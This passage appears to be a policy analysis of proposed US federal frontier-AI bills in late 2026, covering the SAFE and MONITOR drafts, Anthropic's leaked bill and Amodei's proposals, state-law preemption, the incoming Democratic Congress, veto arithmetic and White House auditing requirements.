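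Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after becoming law, although the emergency powers would begin almost at once. If the president signed it in March 2027, the main requirements would start in September 2028. By then, Kokotajlo estimates, companies might be close to fully automating AI research.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, whereas the June draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have frozen state laws on AI development. Obernolte co-led the original FRONTIER Act but has not formally joined the revised version, so SAFE has the only Republican sponsor among the three. Trahan says she and Obernolte are still talking.

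The bills have little chance of passing in the current Congress, which ends in early January. Publishing them now lets other members, companies and advocates respond before the new Congress meets. Constituents can also ask their members for particular changes, such as a shorter delay in the SAFE draft.

The election's influence on these bills is harder to judge. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that voters backed AI guardrails in the midterms and that Democrats should not wait until 2028 to deliver them. The polls don't show a mandate for any particular bill. But Trahan's reading may influence Congress even if it overstates what voters meant, because members act on what they believe will help them at the next election. Work on frontier AI bills had also begun before November, and the Hugging Face breach had given members a separate reason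 to act. The election probably had more effect on how ambitious the bills were, especially in their treatment of state laws, than on whether members introduced them.

### Anthropic's bill and Amodei's proposals

AI companies were trying to influence the text of a federal law before the election. On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

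The requirement to go to court would have made the blocking power hard to use. Officials would have needed strong evidence of a danger that had not yet occurred, and much of that evidence would have belonged to the company. The three December proposals gave the initial decision to the government. A company could presumably still challenge it in court, but the model would stay blocked in the meantime unless a judge intervened.

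In November, Amodei asked for considerably more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. Amodei also proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but opposed a general pause. The evaluators and the attention to pace resemble parts of the SAFE draft, but this does not show who influenced whom. Safety researchers had proposed similar measures, and the draft's sponsors may have reached them independently.

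Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of its own regulation. Anthropic could benefit from rules that it can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. But a company can have a selfish reason for proposing a good rule, and a block on risky training would restrict Anthropic too. The leaked bill is better evidence for Sacks's charge than Amodei's essay, because the bill would have limited both federal power and some state power over companies like Anthropic.

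Public criticism seems to have weakened Anthropic's position on preemption. The company agreed to revise its wording after the draft leaked, and six weeks later none of the main bills overrode stronger state laws. The critics were mostly specialists, though, and without the leak they couldn't have criticised the confidential draft, nor could ordinary constituents have written to their members of Congress about it.

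### What changes in January 2027

Democrats will take over committee chairs and subpoena power, as Bracy (2026) notes in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*. House Democrats will no longer have to ask a Republican Speaker for hearings, as Greg Casar and his colleagues did after the OpenAI breach, and their chairs will be able to demand documents that companies refuse to release. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, who has proposed a federal role in testing AI, is in line to take over the Commerce Committee from Ted Cruz.

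Hearings are therefore the safest prediction. WilmerHale expects Democrats to examine how companies test their models before release and monitor them afterwards. The firm sells advice to companies under investigation, so it has a commercial reason to stress the risk of being investigated, but the forecast is plausible. WilmerHale also expects questions about exports of AI chips, the use of AI in military planning, and AI companies' donations to the president's White House ballroom project. Those subjects could take up much of the time that advocates hope will go to frontier AI safety.

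Leaders of the new majority can also bring a bill to the floor, so it can pass the House much more easily. Democrats had won at least 256 of the 435 seats by mid-November, but they are less certain to agree on a bill. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) points out that many different kinds of Democrat won and that they agree on little about AI. The party gained seats in places as conservative as Kansas, where it had not won a Senate race since 1932, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Members from such states may want data centres for their jobs and tax revenue, or may hesitate to slow American companies while China continues to develop AI.

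In the Senate, Democrats will still need four Republican votes to pass most bills. Hashim thinks these votes will be easier to find because the defeat will embolden Republicans to oppose Trump, and because the failure of the industry's super PACs will make members less afraid of them. Both points are open to some doubt. Several of the Republicans most open to compromise lost their seats, including Susan Collins, who had cosponsored the amendment against the moratorium on state AI laws. Those who remain mostly represent safer states, where they have more to fear from a primary challenger than from a Democrat. Leading the Future still has its unspent money, and Bores, the candidate it spent the most to defeat, lost.

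Hashim nevertheless expects Congress to pass a law stronger than the original FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. That would be very fast, because both chambers have to organise their committees and the bill's sponsors have to settle the differences between three proposals. A liability rule like the one in the SAFE draft could also involve the judiciary committees. Unlike with TikTok, the two parties have not agreed on what a frontier AI law should do.

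### The president's signature and White House action

President Trump can veto any AI bill until January 2029. To override a veto, Congress would need 67 senators and, if every member votes, 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republican votes in the Senate and around 30 in the House. Since the election, Democrats can pass a bill with modest Republican support, but they can't enact one that the president firmly opposes.

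Democrats have some leverage. They can attach AI rules to a spending or defence bill that Trump wants to sign, and the Senate majority can hold up his nominees. Hashim also speculates that Trump, who hates losing, may blame his advisers for the party's defeat and accept rules he would once have rejected. But Trump opposed the calls for a slowdown in September, and had already backed attempts to override state laws, which the December bills would protect. A deal might require Democrats to give up part of that protection, reviving the argument that has held up federal legislation since 2025.

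The White House has begun to act without Congress. Its SI Force, which deals with frontier AI, has given developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releasing advanced models. Some of what the bills' supporters want may already be happening, at least in outline, and considerably faster than the SAFE draft would require.

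This could reduce the demand for a law. A senator who is unsure about licensing can say that the White House is handling the problem. President Biden's executive order may have made legislation seem less urgent in 2023 in the same way. Voters who want the government to "do something" about AI may also be satisfied by news that companies have hired auditors, even if they don't know who chose the auditors or what happens if the auditors find a serious danger.

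White House action could just as well make a law easier to pass. Companies that already pay for audits and wait for approval have less to lose from a statute requiring both, and Republicans would find it awkward to denounce a system their own president uses. Congress would then have a narrower choice than in 2023. It could make these arrangements permanent, with penalties and public reporting, or leave them to an administration that can change or abandon them at any time.
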